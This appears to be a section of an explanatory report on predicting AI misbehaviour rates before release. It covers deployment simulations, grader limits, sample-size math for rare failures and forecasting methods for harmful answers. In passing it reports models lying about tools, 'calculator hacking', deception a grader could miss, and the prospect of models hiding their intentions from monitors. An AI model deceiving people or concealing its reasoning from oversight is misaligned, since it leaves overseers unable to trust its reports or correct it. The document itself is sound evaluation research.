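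Even within ChatGPT, the researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Privacy was a good reason for some of these exclusions. But a person planning a fraud has more reason than most to use a temporary chat or withhold their data, so the sample may underrepresent deliberate misuse.

Williams and colleagues say that new applications, and new connectors that link a model to other services, could change what people ask. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what a model lets people do. A developer launching an entirely new product has no old conversations to replay.

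Forecasts based on WildChat suggest how large the errors could then become. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Forecasts for these were about 37 times further off than for the other categories, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. The age of the data may not be the only reason for the errors, since one of the six categories, calculator hacking, was difficult to predict even from recent conversations.

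OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem inside the company. In a small, closely watched release to staff, a model that could work by itself for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved its monitoring and then let staff use the model again. The company does not say whether it had run a deployment simulation, but sessions with earlier models would have contained few situations of this kind because those models gave up sooner.

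The simulation's audit also covered only new forms of misbehaviour by the model, not new ways people might use it. It would not have flagged a harmless-looking request made for a fraudulent purpose. OpenAI says the method could measure other things, and the same conversations could presumably help it look for new uses, but the study did not try this.

### Why a misbehaviour rate does not measure harm

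The grader assesses only the conversation, not what happens afterwards. It counts a hateful paragraph once whether the user deletes it or posts it to a million people, and it counts a false answer the same whether or not anyone believes it.

The simulation predicts a rate per reply and, like capability tests and red-teaming, doesn't estimate how many people will use the model. Help with violent crime fell from 25.0 to 15.9 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the number of replies had doubled over the same period, total cases would still have risen by 27% (2 × 15.9 / 25.0 ≈ 1.27).

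Comparing the forecast with real use can also miss errors, because the same grader produces both figures. If it consistently overlooks a certain kind of deception, both figures will be too low but will still match. The grader could read the models' written reasoning, which often reveals an intention to deceive, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

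### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing this at least once in a random sample of 1 million is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%**

The sample has roughly a 90% chance of containing no sign of the problem. The team would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

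Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they could therefore rule out only new types that occurred more often than about once in 35,000. For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour at that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day.

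Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller sample. In an ordinary test, evaluators ask a question once and record whether the answer is harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a question will get a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. By this measure, a question the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 is more worrying than one it refuses 999,999 times out of a million, although an ordinary test would probably record a refusal for both.

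The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. For each question with probability *p*, they calculate a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

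In an invented example, the most effective of 100 test questions gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the highest rate in the test was once in 10,000.

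Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions asking Anthropic's Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000 questions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information.

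This method, like the formula for expected harm, depends heavily on the number of attempts. If 100,000 people each ask a question that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets such an answer is about 63%. A model can therefore pass a small test and still be dangerous when many people use it, even if its capabilities haven't changed.

The method assumes that later questions will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied the effect of asking more questions, but not of different people asking them. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model's answers and that people may use the model in new settings. They also checked only deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the trend could change beyond that.

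Later work measures rare failures with fewer tests but still depends on choosing the right questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that takes a given question, samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, and corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by a mathematical procedure and can estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 tests. They caution that these probabilities depend on the procedure and do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

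Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the questions people ask. A developer could then see when the highest probabilities of a harmful answer are rising, and act before such an answer becomes likely. The forecasts would depend less on guesses about future users, but the developer would need to see the questions, which it cannot do with open weights.
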